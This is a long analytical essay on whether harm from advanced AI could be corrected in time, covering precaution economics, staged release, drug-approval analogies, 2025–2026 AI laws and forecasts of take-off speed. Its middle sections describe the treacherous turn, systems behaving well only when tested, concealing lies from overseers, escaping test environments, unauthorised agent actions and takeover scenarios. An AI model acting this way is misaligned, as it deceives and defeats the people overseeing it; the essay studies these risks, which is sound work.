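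The table also leaves out damage after the second period, which matters a great deal when nobody can stop the harm. If the damage outlasted the product by one period, the value of launching in the second and fourth rows would fall from 7 to 1. If it outlasted the product by two periods, the value would be −5, and never launching would be better.

Refinements such as option value may matter less than the basic estimate of the danger. The OECD describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica which found that option value justified more conservation, but was much less important than questions such as what the forests were worth to the rest of the world. The same is probably true of AI. If one person puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million and another puts it at one in ten, their disagreement about when to act will seldom be due to one of them overlooking option value.

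### The case for learning through use

The best argument against precaution is probably the one in the last two rows of the table. If a company can discover the danger only through use, then waiting one period means losing that period's benefits, learning nothing, and facing the same gamble afterward.

Other economists had argued, against Arrow and Fisher's result, that the case for some development is stronger if information comes only from development. Fisher and Hanemann agree. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, reaches a similar conclusion and illustrates it with the release of genetically modified organisms. When only an irreversible commitment produces the information, the usual reason for holding back can disappear.

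AI seems to fit this description fairly well, given the limits of testing. The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, notes that people have kept finding new capabilities in leading models for many months after deployment. He sees this as a reason to make developers show that the risk is small before they deploy a model. Someone who thinks the harm could be corrected could use the same limits to argue for releasing the model, since no laboratory test will settle the question.

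Precaution also has risks. Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that a strong rule against creating risks is "literally paralyzing", because inaction creates risks too. An AI system that helps to find a cure for a disease can't help the patients who die while a regulator is examining it. A cautious company may also lose its lead to a careless one and never get it back.

Appealing to irreversibility doesn't settle the matter either, because a delay is also irreversible. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the example of an oil project in Alaska that starts five years late. Nobody can later supply the oil that was missing in those years. He also contrasts two attitudes to uncertainty, "act, then learn" and "wait and learn". In climate policy, waiting usually means putting off rules while emissions continue, but with a new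 AI model it would mean putting off the release. So a person who says we should wait for more evidence could be arguing for more precaution or for less.

As a partial answer, the European Environment Agency recommends responding to an early warning with both precautionary measures and more research. If the research shows the alarm was false, the government can lift the measures, and society has lost only the technology's benefits during the delay. If the government does nothing and the alarm turns out to be real, the damage may already be irreversible.

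This asymmetry is convincing for the worst outcomes but not for all of them. A patient who dies waiting for a drug suffers an irreversible loss. But a drug approved late can still help people who fall ill afterwards, whereas humanity could not recover from a permanent loss of control. The agency's answer also assumes that the research can be done without a full release. If it can't, the government will never learn whether to lift the measures, and the delay becomes a permanent ban.

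### Testing on a small scale

Even if people can learn only from use, they may not need much of it. Fisher and Hanemann think how much the objection matters in practice depends on whether development is the only source of information, and on how much development it takes. An oil company might need to drill off the coast of California to find out whether there is oil, but a few exploratory wells would be enough. Biologists can study whether a forest's plants have medicinal uses without cutting it down.

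A staged release is the equivalent of an exploratory well. Suppose that the company in the example first releases its product to 5% of its customers, and that this is enough to reveal any danger. The trial brings a benefit of 0.5 and causes expected damage of 0.3. In the second period, the full launch is worth 9 on average, and the damage that continues from the trial costs another 0.3. The total is

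0.5 − 0.3 + 9 − 0.3 = 8.9

The staged release is much better than launching fully (7) or waiting (4), and almost as good as learning the truth without losing anything (9). The gain comes from limiting damage that nobody can stop. If withdrawal would stop the damage, the staged release is worth only 9.2, against 13 for a full launch, so caution sacrifices value when mistakes can be corrected.

The calculation assumes that a small release does proportionately little harm. This is reasonable for a drug, whose side effects don't spread between patients, but not for a virus or an AI system that could copy itself onto other computers. If a trial on 5% of customers could start the full damage of 60 per period, it would be worth 0.5 − 6 + 9 − 6 = −2.5, which is worse than never releasing the product.

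The trial also has to reveal the danger. If a misaligned system behaves well while its developers are watching, a successful trial will increase confidence without making anyone safer. Developers can reduce this problem by testing a model in isolation, limiting what it can reach and looking for signs that it detects the test, but they can't be sure they have removed it.

Risk also accumulates over repeated releases. Häggström discusses computer scientist Scott Aaronson's suggestion that a 2% chance of extinction might be acceptable for AI development as a whole, and warns against applying such a figure to each new model. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of extinction would pass 50% at the 35th release. Staged release is a good way to learn about ordinary failures, but taking small steps does not by itself make the whole series safe.

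### Drug approval and its delays

Drug approval is the best-known system that combines staged testing with the power to block a product. In the United States, a company can't market a new drug until the FDA approves it. The last stage of testing usually requires at least two well-controlled studies, each with between several hundred and 3,000 patients. The power to withhold approval let the agency keep thalidomide off the American market.

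*Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2014) describes a drawback of the US drug approval system, a "drug lag" in which Americans waited for medicines that patients elsewhere already had. The cancer drug Eloxatin reached the United States in 2002, after at least 29 other countries had approved it.

Much of the lag was avoidable. A 1992 law set target times for reviews and let the FDA charge drug companies fees to help pay for them. In 1993, the median time to approval was 22 months for standard drugs and 14 months for priority drugs, which offer major advances. By 2003, the medians had fallen to about 12 and 6 months. A later study found that the United States no longer had a clear lag on average. So the delay caused by an approval system depends partly on how well the government staffs it. Still, even six months would be a long wait in AI, where companies can replace their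 best models within a year.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser think that the FDA remains too cautious, especially about risks it doesn't understand well. One reason is that regulators worry more about being blamed for approving a drug that kills people than for rejecting one that would have saved them. They also argue that regulators can learn more about an uncertain risk over time. Suppose one drug is known to harm 1% of patients, while another has an even chance of harming nobody or harming 2%. The two look equally risky at first. But if doctors can find out which kind the second drug is, the regulator can withdraw it if it is harmful and keep it if it is harmless. The uncertain drug is therefore the better choice over several years.

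This argument works well for drugs but is much weaker for anything that can't be withdrawn, because it assumes, like the first row of the table, that people can act on what they learn. When a harm is irreversible, a bad outcome of the gamble remains even after everyone has understood it.

Approving a drug doesn't remove the need for later correction. A side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000 has only about a 26% chance of appearing among 3,000 patients. Of 548 new drugs the FDA approved between 1975 and 1999, 45 later had to carry the most serious type of safety warning, and 16 left the market. Approval also covers only particular uses, and doctors can prescribe a drug for others. In a 2001 survey of American doctors, about 73% of these "off-label" uses had little or no scientific support.

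That last problem would be worse for AI. A drug regulator can ask whether a medicine works for high blood pressure, but a general-purpose model has no single use that a regulator could approve it for. An approval system would probably have to test for dangerous capabilities and signs of misalignment instead, and scientists know much less about measuring those than blood pressure.

### What the new AI rules can stop

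The American and European AI rules of 2025 and 2026 are much weaker than drug approval. The weakest is the accord that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). An auditor's objections might persuade a company to hold back a model, but the accord is voluntary, so the government can't use it to stop or punish a release.

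California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is binding. The largest developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, report on new models when they release them, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. A violation can cost up to $1 million. The law doesn't set a maximum level of risk or let officials block a release, so a developer can comply with it and still deploy a model that many experts consider dangerous.

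New York came closer to a rule about release. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The final version dropped that prohibition. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), it takes effect on 1 January 2027 and relies on published safety plans and incident reports, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These fines are far smaller than the cost of a serious precaution, so the company in the earlier liability example would not spend $10 billion on safety to avoid them.

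Incident reports could still shorten the correction lag if somebody has the power to act on them. A developer must report a safety incident to New York within 72 hours, so officials may hear about a failure long before it reaches a court.

The European Union has that power. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce any "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

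The Commission can therefore act before a model has harmed anyone, unlike a court awarding damages. But a developer doesn't need its approval to release a model, so the Commission has to discover the danger and make its case while the model may already be in use. Delay under the European system therefore falls on whoever the model might harm, whereas a drug company bears the burden of delay itself because it has to persuade the FDA before it can start selling.

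Withdrawal also works much better for models that run only on their developer's computers, because the developer can switch them off for every customer at once. If the developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone may have downloaded a copy. The Commission can order the developer to stop distributing the weights, but it can't recall the copies.

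## Arguments that misalignment harm would come too suddenly to correct

Being able to withdraw a dangerous model helps only if someone notices the danger while withdrawal still works. Several prominent writers on AI doubt that anyone would, because they think a misaligned system could go from apparently harmless to unstoppable with almost no warning. They give different reasons, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

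### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that trial and error can't work for risks to humanity's existence, because nobody gets to learn from the error. Engineers made aircraft safe partly by finding out why some of them crashed, which they could do only because the crashes left people alive to investigate and design better aircraft.

That applies to any existential risk. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom added an argument specific to AI, which he called the "treacherous turn". It has roughly four steps.

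1. A system with aims its developers would reject can usually achieve more of them if it keeps running and gains influence.
2. While the system is weak, its developers can retrain it or switch it off, so open misbehaviour would set its aims back.
3. A system able to work this out will behave well while it is weak, whatever its aims are.
4. Once nobody could stop it, it has no further reason to behave well, and it acts on its aims.

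A system at the third step looks like an aligned one from the outside. Bostrom imagines a future in which early driverless vehicles have accidents and smarter versions have fewer. People conclude from years of data that more intelligence makes AI safer. But the accidents came from incompetence, so people can't tell from the data how a highly competent system with the wrong aims would behave.

Carlsmith recounts a small, real example of good behaviour confined to tests. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast his simulated organisms reproduced. He measured each mutant's reproduction rate in a separate test environment and deleted any that reproduced faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing during it. When Ofria randomised the test's inputs, they evolved to reproduce quickly only some of the time, which let some of them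 pass. The experiment shows that selecting for good test results can produce organisms that behave well only during tests. It isn't an example of waiting for a chance to take over, because the organisms had no plans.

A treacherous turn shortens the warning window by delaying the first recognisable sign of harm without moving the point of no return. For the window to vanish altogether, the system would have to judge its own strength very accurately. If it overestimated itself, it would act too early, and its developers would catch it and learn from the attempt. But Carlsmith notes that the understanding that lets a system see why power is useful may be much the same as what lets it foresee getting caught. If so, the period of clumsy, visible attempts could be short, or might never happen.

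### The first attempt that matters

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued similarly in 2022 that researchers can experiment freely on systems too weak to kill everyone, but that somebody will eventually run one that is strong enough. The methods that controlled the weaker systems must then, he said, work on the stronger one under conditions where nobody could test them beforehand, and a bad enough failure would leave nobody alive to try again.

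Yudkowsky thinks people would solve the alignment problem within a century if they could retry after every catastrophe. But he thinks they have a deadline, because other developers would catch up with the leader within a couple of years, and one of them would run a dangerous system even if the leader held back.

This argument doesn't depend on deception. A system that honestly does what its training rewarded might still behave differently once it is capable enough to have new options. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, describes some small-scale evidence for this from experiments by Pan and colleagues, who trained AI agents on slightly wrong goals. The more capable agents strayed further from what the researchers wanted, and sometimes the change was very sudden. Hadshar still judged the evidence for misaligned power-seeking "concerning but inconclusive",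 and knew of no public example of it. The unauthorised actions by AI agents in 2026 mean that there are now public examples, but they don't necessarily change her overall judgement.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares put the argument to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They divide the future into a time before AI could kill everyone and a time after, and argue that all the testing has to happen in the first period even though the system's behavior in the second is what matters. One of their comparisons is with space probes, which engineers can test for years on the ground but can't reach for repairs after launch. Skilled teams have lost probes to quite simple mistakes.

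The comparison is useful for showing that testing and use can differ in ways that matter, but less useful for estimating the odds of failure. Many probes have worked on their first flight, and their engineers had learned from earlier launches, including failed ones. Yudkowsky's critics disagree with him mainly about how much the developers of a dangerous AI system could learn from its predecessors.

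### Why an error would be so costly

Carlsmith's comparison between a plane crash and an escaped virus gives another reason for concern, which is that a capable system seeking power would work against the people who wanted to stop it. Nuclear contamination is also hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread. Each computer or bank account the system gained could make it harder to stop.

He infers that safety standards would have to be different in kind. Nobody designs an ordinary bridge to survive a nuclear attack, but a building that stored a virus capable of killing nearly everyone should survive one, because the risk of such an attack is too high to ignore. He doesn't find the record of high-security biological laboratories and nuclear facilities reassuring.

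But Carlsmith also lists many obstacles between seeking power and getting it. A runaway system would need computers to run on, and probably money, human helpers or automated factories. Some of these are hard to acquire unnoticed. Its success at hacking would depend on the defences of the time, which other AI systems might have strengthened. Even a system that outperformed every individual person might not outperform a large organisation with good AI. So the virus comparison is a strong argument that late correction could fail, but it doesn't show how quickly the harm would spread.

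### Five meanings of take-off

People who disagree about how suddenly AI harm would arrive often use the word "take-off" for different things. Carlsmith, writing in 2021, uses it for the transition from AI somewhat more advanced than that year's to AI that is much more capable and riskier. He distinguishes five versions of take-off. The last column of the table applies them to the warning window, which he doesn't discuss in those terms.

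| Version | What happens | Likely effect on the warning window |
|---|---|---|
| Fast take-off | The passage takes very little time | Shortens it |
| Discontinuous take-off | Progress is much faster than past trends suggested | People prepare for a longer window than they get |
| Concentrated take-off | One group, or an AI system itself, ends up with far more powerful AI than anyone else | Leaves fewer outsiders able to detect or resist the harm |
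| Intelligence explosion | AI speeds up AI research, and capabilities grow explosively for a time | Shortens it more as the process continues |
| Recursive self-improvement | One particular system repeatedly improves itself | May hide the early stages inside one company |

These can occur separately. Progress could be fast but still follow an established trend, with several companies about level. It could also be fast for reasons unrelated to AI doing research, for example if a new method suddenly made better use of computers companies already owned.

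Carlsmith thinks that any of the five would make a difference but that serious risk requires none of them. If nearly all the most capable systems sought power in unintended ways and also ran most of science and the economy, humans would be in a weak position, even if this had taken decades and no single system was dominant. Showing that take-off will be slow therefore answers only part of the case, because catastrophe could also come gradually.

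### Would warning shots be enough?

A warning shot is an early, limited failure that reveals a danger while people can still correct it. Carlsmith expects some because weaker systems are easier to catch and developers will try to provoke bad behaviour in controlled conditions. If a system lies to its developers or breaks out of its test environment, that is evidence about its training methods, and probably about other systems trained the same way. He would like such failures to come early, since that leaves more time to respond.

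He gives three reasons they may still not be enough. The most basic is that recognising a problem doesn't solve it. Research may take longer than the time available, and some apparent solutions would only hide the fault. If developers penalise a system whenever they catch it lying, they may train it to tell only the lies they can't detect. They would observe fewer lies whether this happened or the system became honest.

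Visible failures may also become rarer as systems become more capable, even if no one has made them safer, because a more capable system is better at predicting what its overseers will notice. Developers might then conclude that they had fixed the earlier failures, or that the systems had failed only because they weren't intelligent enough. Similarly, better trawlers kept catches high in the cod fishery as the fish disappeared.

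Carlsmith's other reason is that some developers may press on despite a danger that everybody recognises. They may estimate the risk to be lower than others do, or accept it for profit or power, and more careful competitors will feel pressure to follow. He compares this with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began discussing it at high levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. Emissions were still a growing problem when he wrote in 2021.

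The comparison may be too pessimistic, because a serious AI failure could be much easier to trace to its cause than a heatwave. Carlsmith himself describes how a frightening incident might lead to recalls, then to new laws and international agreements, including bans that would have seemed politically impossible before. Countries have avoided human cloning, and some cut back on nuclear power after accidents, perhaps by more than was wise. These examples show that societies can respond strongly to a warning, but not that they would do so within months.

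### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, answered Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that alignment has to work on the first critical attempt. But he thinks Yudkowsky often moves from that claim to a different one, that nobody can learn anything useful from experiments and failures before that attempt.

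Christiano expects to learn a lot beforehand, mainly because he thinks progress will be continuous. Developers train systems as their abilities gradually increase, so the methods don't have to work across a single large leap from weak to strong. He expects that before any system can overpower humanity with some exotic technology, others will have done slightly less impressive things. He doubts that systems could hide their abilities throughout, because training keeps selecting for those that perform well. He also expects AI to get gradually better at AI research, rather than cross a threshold and then improve itself very quickly. By the time it can double the pace of AI research, it should also be able to speed up alignment research a great deal.

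Researchers can also study deception before it becomes dangerous by deliberately producing it in weaker systems. This seems right to me, though it depends on deception in weaker systems resembling deception in stronger ones.

Christiano concedes, however, that an AI catastrophe could well look like an abrupt coup, with little opportunity for resistance. He expects AI to go from having a large impact to transforming the world unrecognisably in years rather than decades, and sees a real chance that it takes only months. He also points out that companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. He thinks this makes the scientific problem only somewhat harder but the institutional problem vastly harder. The histories of tobacco and asbestos support that distinction, since most of the delay came after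 the science was clear.

Gradual progress also doesn't rule out a sudden change later. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* describes a path on which AI improves gradually and predictably until it can do research on its own, then jumps to superintelligence unless somebody intervenes. On that view, the hard part is stopping at a system that is capable enough to help with safety but not yet far more capable than its overseers.

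Clara Collier, who edits the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that the 2025 book's case relies on a sudden leap in capability that Yudkowsky and Soares do little to defend. The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar criticism. Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly answer that even gradual progress must at some point pass the level at which a system could defeat humanity. But the critics are right that the size of the last step matters. If each system is only slightly more capable than one that people have studied closely, they will know much more about what to expect on the first critical attempt.

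Christiano has since become more alarmed about the pace of AI progress. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he said in November that very rapid progress could come very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. This is consistent with his earlier reply, which was about whether people could learn from weaker systems, but they may have much less time to do so than he once hoped.

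### How speed affects the warning window

A simple formula helps to separate the pace of progress from the suddenness of harm. Suppose that misaligned systems first cause recognisable trouble at one level of capability, and that nobody could stop them at some higher level. If capability has to double n times to get from one to the other, and each doubling takes d months, the warning window is

W = n × d

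Six doublings of seven months each give a window of 42 months. At four months per doubling, the window is 24 months, about how long it took to pass new laws after thalidomide, Bhopal and the Boeing crashes. Concealment would shorten the window by reducing the number of doublings left. If systems hid their misbehaviour until only one four-month doubling remained, a company would have long enough to switch off its own model, but a legislature probably wouldn't have long enough to pass a law.

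The six doublings are invented, and nobody knows the true value of n. It may not be fixed, because better defences would raise the level at which a system becomes unstoppable. Forecasters have concentrated on d, which is hard to measure but easier than n.

### What the measurements of speed measure

The best-known measure of d comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. METR originally found that this had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, it revised its figures and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024.

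The measure has limits. A company can't leave a system unsupervised if it succeeds only half the time. METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks are too short to measure them well, and the best models have reached that range. Most of the tasks also involve software or similar work that a computer can mark, which is usually tidier than real work.

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues that the last problem is serious. He compared the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. Four months at one company is a short record, but the data come from real work, which the benchmark can only approximate.

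The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has changed its predictions several times this year.

- In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their estimates of METR's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is a system so useful that a leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
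- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added forecasts based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. All three methods gave similar dates. The group also estimated that progress was running at 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, its well-known scenario.
- In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. With such systems, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human ones and no AI.

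The November change followed METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Mowshowitz thinks the forecasters moved in the right direction but that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

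The method based on programmers' speed shows how much these dates depend on uncertain inputs. Kokotajlo estimated in August that AI made programmers at leading companies twice as fast, a gain of 1 over their speed without it. He assumed that this gain doubles every five months and that an automated coder would require a speed-up of 20 times, or a gain of 19. Reaching that would take a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. But he thought the current speed-up could conceivably be as low as 1.04 times, in which case it would take about 44 months.

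The AI Futures Project's forecasts also assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically possible, without governments or companies deliberately slowing it. When the group allowed for the time needed to train new models, very fast take-offs became less likely in its forecasting model.

Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in spring 2026, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The survey used a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also found that its experts tend to underestimate progress on benchmarks. But the date does not determine how suddenly the harm would come. AI could take until 2050 to become dangerous and then pass the critical level within weeks, or reach that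 level in 2028 after years of visible trouble.

Companies are still looking for better measures. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI published how its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, has improved over time. OpenAI proposed that the industry use perplexity to pace development. Perplexity is easy to compare, but we can't learn much about a model's aims from how well it predicts text.

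### Could AI research speed itself up?

The warning window would shrink fastest if d itself kept falling because AI was doing more of the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when this process would sustain itself. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies added no more researchers or computers. It would if

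r × e × k > 1

where r is how strongly algorithms improve in response to more research effort, e is how much research effort rises with AI capability, and k is how much capability rises with better algorithms. The product describes one trip round the loop. If it is below 1, each round of improvement produces a proportionately smaller one, and the acceleration fades.

From past data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate r at about 1 and k at about 6.5. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, e must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. This means each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into a single score, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, which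 works out at 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and conclude that progress isn't yet sustaining its own acceleration but that the effect has been getting stronger.

A larger group reached a similar view that month, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) think recent productivity gains are below the threshold but probably approaching it. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI will be able to carry out research projects lasting months.

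They cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If AI did all the research and r stayed in that range, with no other obstacles, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. In the other calculation, setting r at 1.9 lowers the 15% threshold to about 8%, slightly below the 9% estimate. This shows how little the current data can rule out, but not that AI has crossed the threshold, because the 9% estimate is probably too high.

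Chan and colleagues discuss four things that could slow the process.

- New ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.
- Experiments need computers and training needs data, and either could run short.
- Some research tasks may resist automation.
- Some steps simply take time. A large training run can last three months or more.

The evidence on most of these is thin. If experiments need proportionately more computing power as models grow, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. Nobody outside the AI companies knows whether experiments do need proportionately more.

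Even a partial acceleration would leave less time for correction. If the first of the six doublings takes four months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, the window shrinks from 24 months to about 15. If the pattern never stopped, infinitely many doublings would fit into 20 months. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of runaway growth an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues use the term more loosely, for years of progress compressed into months or less. Something would eventually stop the growth, but it might happen only after the point of no return.

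### Fast progress and sudden harm

These figures measure how quickly AI gets better at certain tasks, mostly programming and AI research. They don't measure how quickly it could take control of anything, so they don't show that harm would be sudden. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate first in narrow areas where a computer can check the answers, such as mathematics and software. Chan and colleagues add that experiments, supply chains and regulation could all slow the effects on the wider world.

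The people responding could speed up too. In computer security, both attackers and defenders can use AI, so defences might keep pace. Biology is less favourable to defenders, because a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to make a vaccine and give it to each person. AI may also do little to speed up parliaments and courts, since much of their delay comes from disagreement rather than a shortage of information or labour.

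Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence of danger emerges. A regulator with a rule already in place could act within days, as aviation authorities did when they grounded the 737 MAX, instead of waiting two years for a new law. But the regulator would need to know what was happening inside AI companies, which use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them. Existing reporting rules either don't properly cover that use or don't specify what companies must report.

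## Arguments that misalignment harm would build up gradually

Many people who study AI expect its harms to build up over years rather than arrive in one sudden failure. That would leave more time to notice a problem, pass laws and withdraw products. Some expect institutions to use the time to adapt, as they have with earlier technologies. Others think slow harm could still go uncorrected, because it would weaken the institutions that would have to correct it.

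### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for adaptation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call even electricity and the internet "normal" technologies, because both changed the world over decades while people stayed in control of them.

In their main argument, Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of an AI method from its use. A method can improve suddenly, but it won't have much effect until somebody builds a product with it and people change how they work. Electricity did little for measured productivity until nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign factories around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar gap with AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI,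 but this came to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. A tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each stage had to be reasonably safe before the next could begin.

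Narayanan and Kapoor think this caution also protects people against misaligned AI. If a robot stole paperclips because somebody told it to fetch some quickly, its developers would take it back for repair long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. The warning window would be long because people would give a system power only gradually, as it proved reliable. But people would also give power to a system that behaved well in order to gain it, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that deception is an engineering problem, and that developers have advantages in solving it, such as being able to examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to help. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that research might settle the question.

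Narayanan and Kapoor also expect markets to reward safety in many cases. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo had a strong safety culture and came out ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. Social media companies, by contrast, competed to make their feeds more compelling, and regulators acted slowly because it was hard to show which harms the feeds had caused. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. So even on this fairly optimistic view, some AI harms could take as long to correct as those of tobacco, where the cause was also hard to prove.

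Their policy is resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They recommend incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, stronger defences against cyberattacks, and more competition, including through openly released models. They oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands through licences or bans on open models. They argue that such rules would be hard to enforce and would leave everyone dependent on a few companies whose mistakes would spread widely.

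Narayanan and Kapoor admit that open releases could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. That advice works for most of their proposals, since a legislature can repeal a reporting rule, but nobody can recall published weights. By Arrow and Fisher's reasoning, it may be worth waiting to learn more before publishing them.

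### How the view has changed since 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor clarified the scope of their claim in a November 2025 *Asterisk* article, written jointly with Kokotajlo and other members of the AI Futures Project, who had forecast a very fast take-off. Both sides agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, and that alignment is still unsolved. They still disagreed about how soon such AI is likely to arrive. This makes "normal technology" a forecast about the coming years rather than a claim about AI in general. Narayanan and Kapoor had already written in their original essay that they did not know what would follow the world they described.

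Scott Alexander, an earlier critic who helped write *AI 2027*, doubted that institutions would slow adoption much. He argued in July 2025 that doctors, lawyers and programmers can start using a chatbot on their own, without waiting for their employers to reorganise around it.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Naam's comparison of forecasts with the use of AI inside OpenAI and Google suggests that performance on real work lags behind performance on benchmarks, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But AI companies can use new systems in their own research as soon as they build them, so the delays that held back electricity in factories would do little to slow an acceleration inside those companies.

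A second difficulty is that AI systems can do harm before they are deployed. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's risks come mainly from deployment, so they consider the speed of invention largely irrelevant. But some of the AI agents that took unauthorised actions in 2026 did so during their developers' own tests. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would not prevent harm during testing.

### Many small harms and one collapse

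The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh doubts that a series of limited harms would stay limited. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), she calls the usual fear about AI the "decisive" hypothesis, in which superintelligent AI could cause an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Under her own "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

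In a decisive catastrophe, a single system gains resources, uses them to gain more, and can reach almost every part of society. In an accumulative one, many unconnected AI systems each do local damage, for example to an election or a financial market. Damage in one area makes other areas more fragile, and society becomes less able to absorb each new shock. A fairly modest event can then trigger the catastrophe, even though the same event a decade earlier might have caused only a brief disruption.

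Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Fake images and videos have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have taken over networks of household devices and use them to attack power grids. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and attempts at a universal basic income have fallen short. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order, and governments are too busy at home to help each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

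In Kasirzadeh's scenario, dozens of companies and governments would each have contributed a little to the collapse, so a court would have trouble finding a defendant even if courts still functioned afterward. The closest parallel among the older cases is asbestos and cigarettes, which multiplied each other's harm and so let asbestos companies blame cigarettes.

However, much of the harm in the scenario comes from AI doing what criminals, governments and companies intend, so only part of it is due to misalignment. Narayanan and Kapoor share many of her worries about inequality, surveillance and lost trust, but think these problems are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

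Kasirzadeh considers a similar objection, that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and gives the example of Covid-19, which disrupted economies everywhere within months. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but not that the damage would be permanent, because most economies recovered within a few years.

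### Christiano's slow failure with a sudden end

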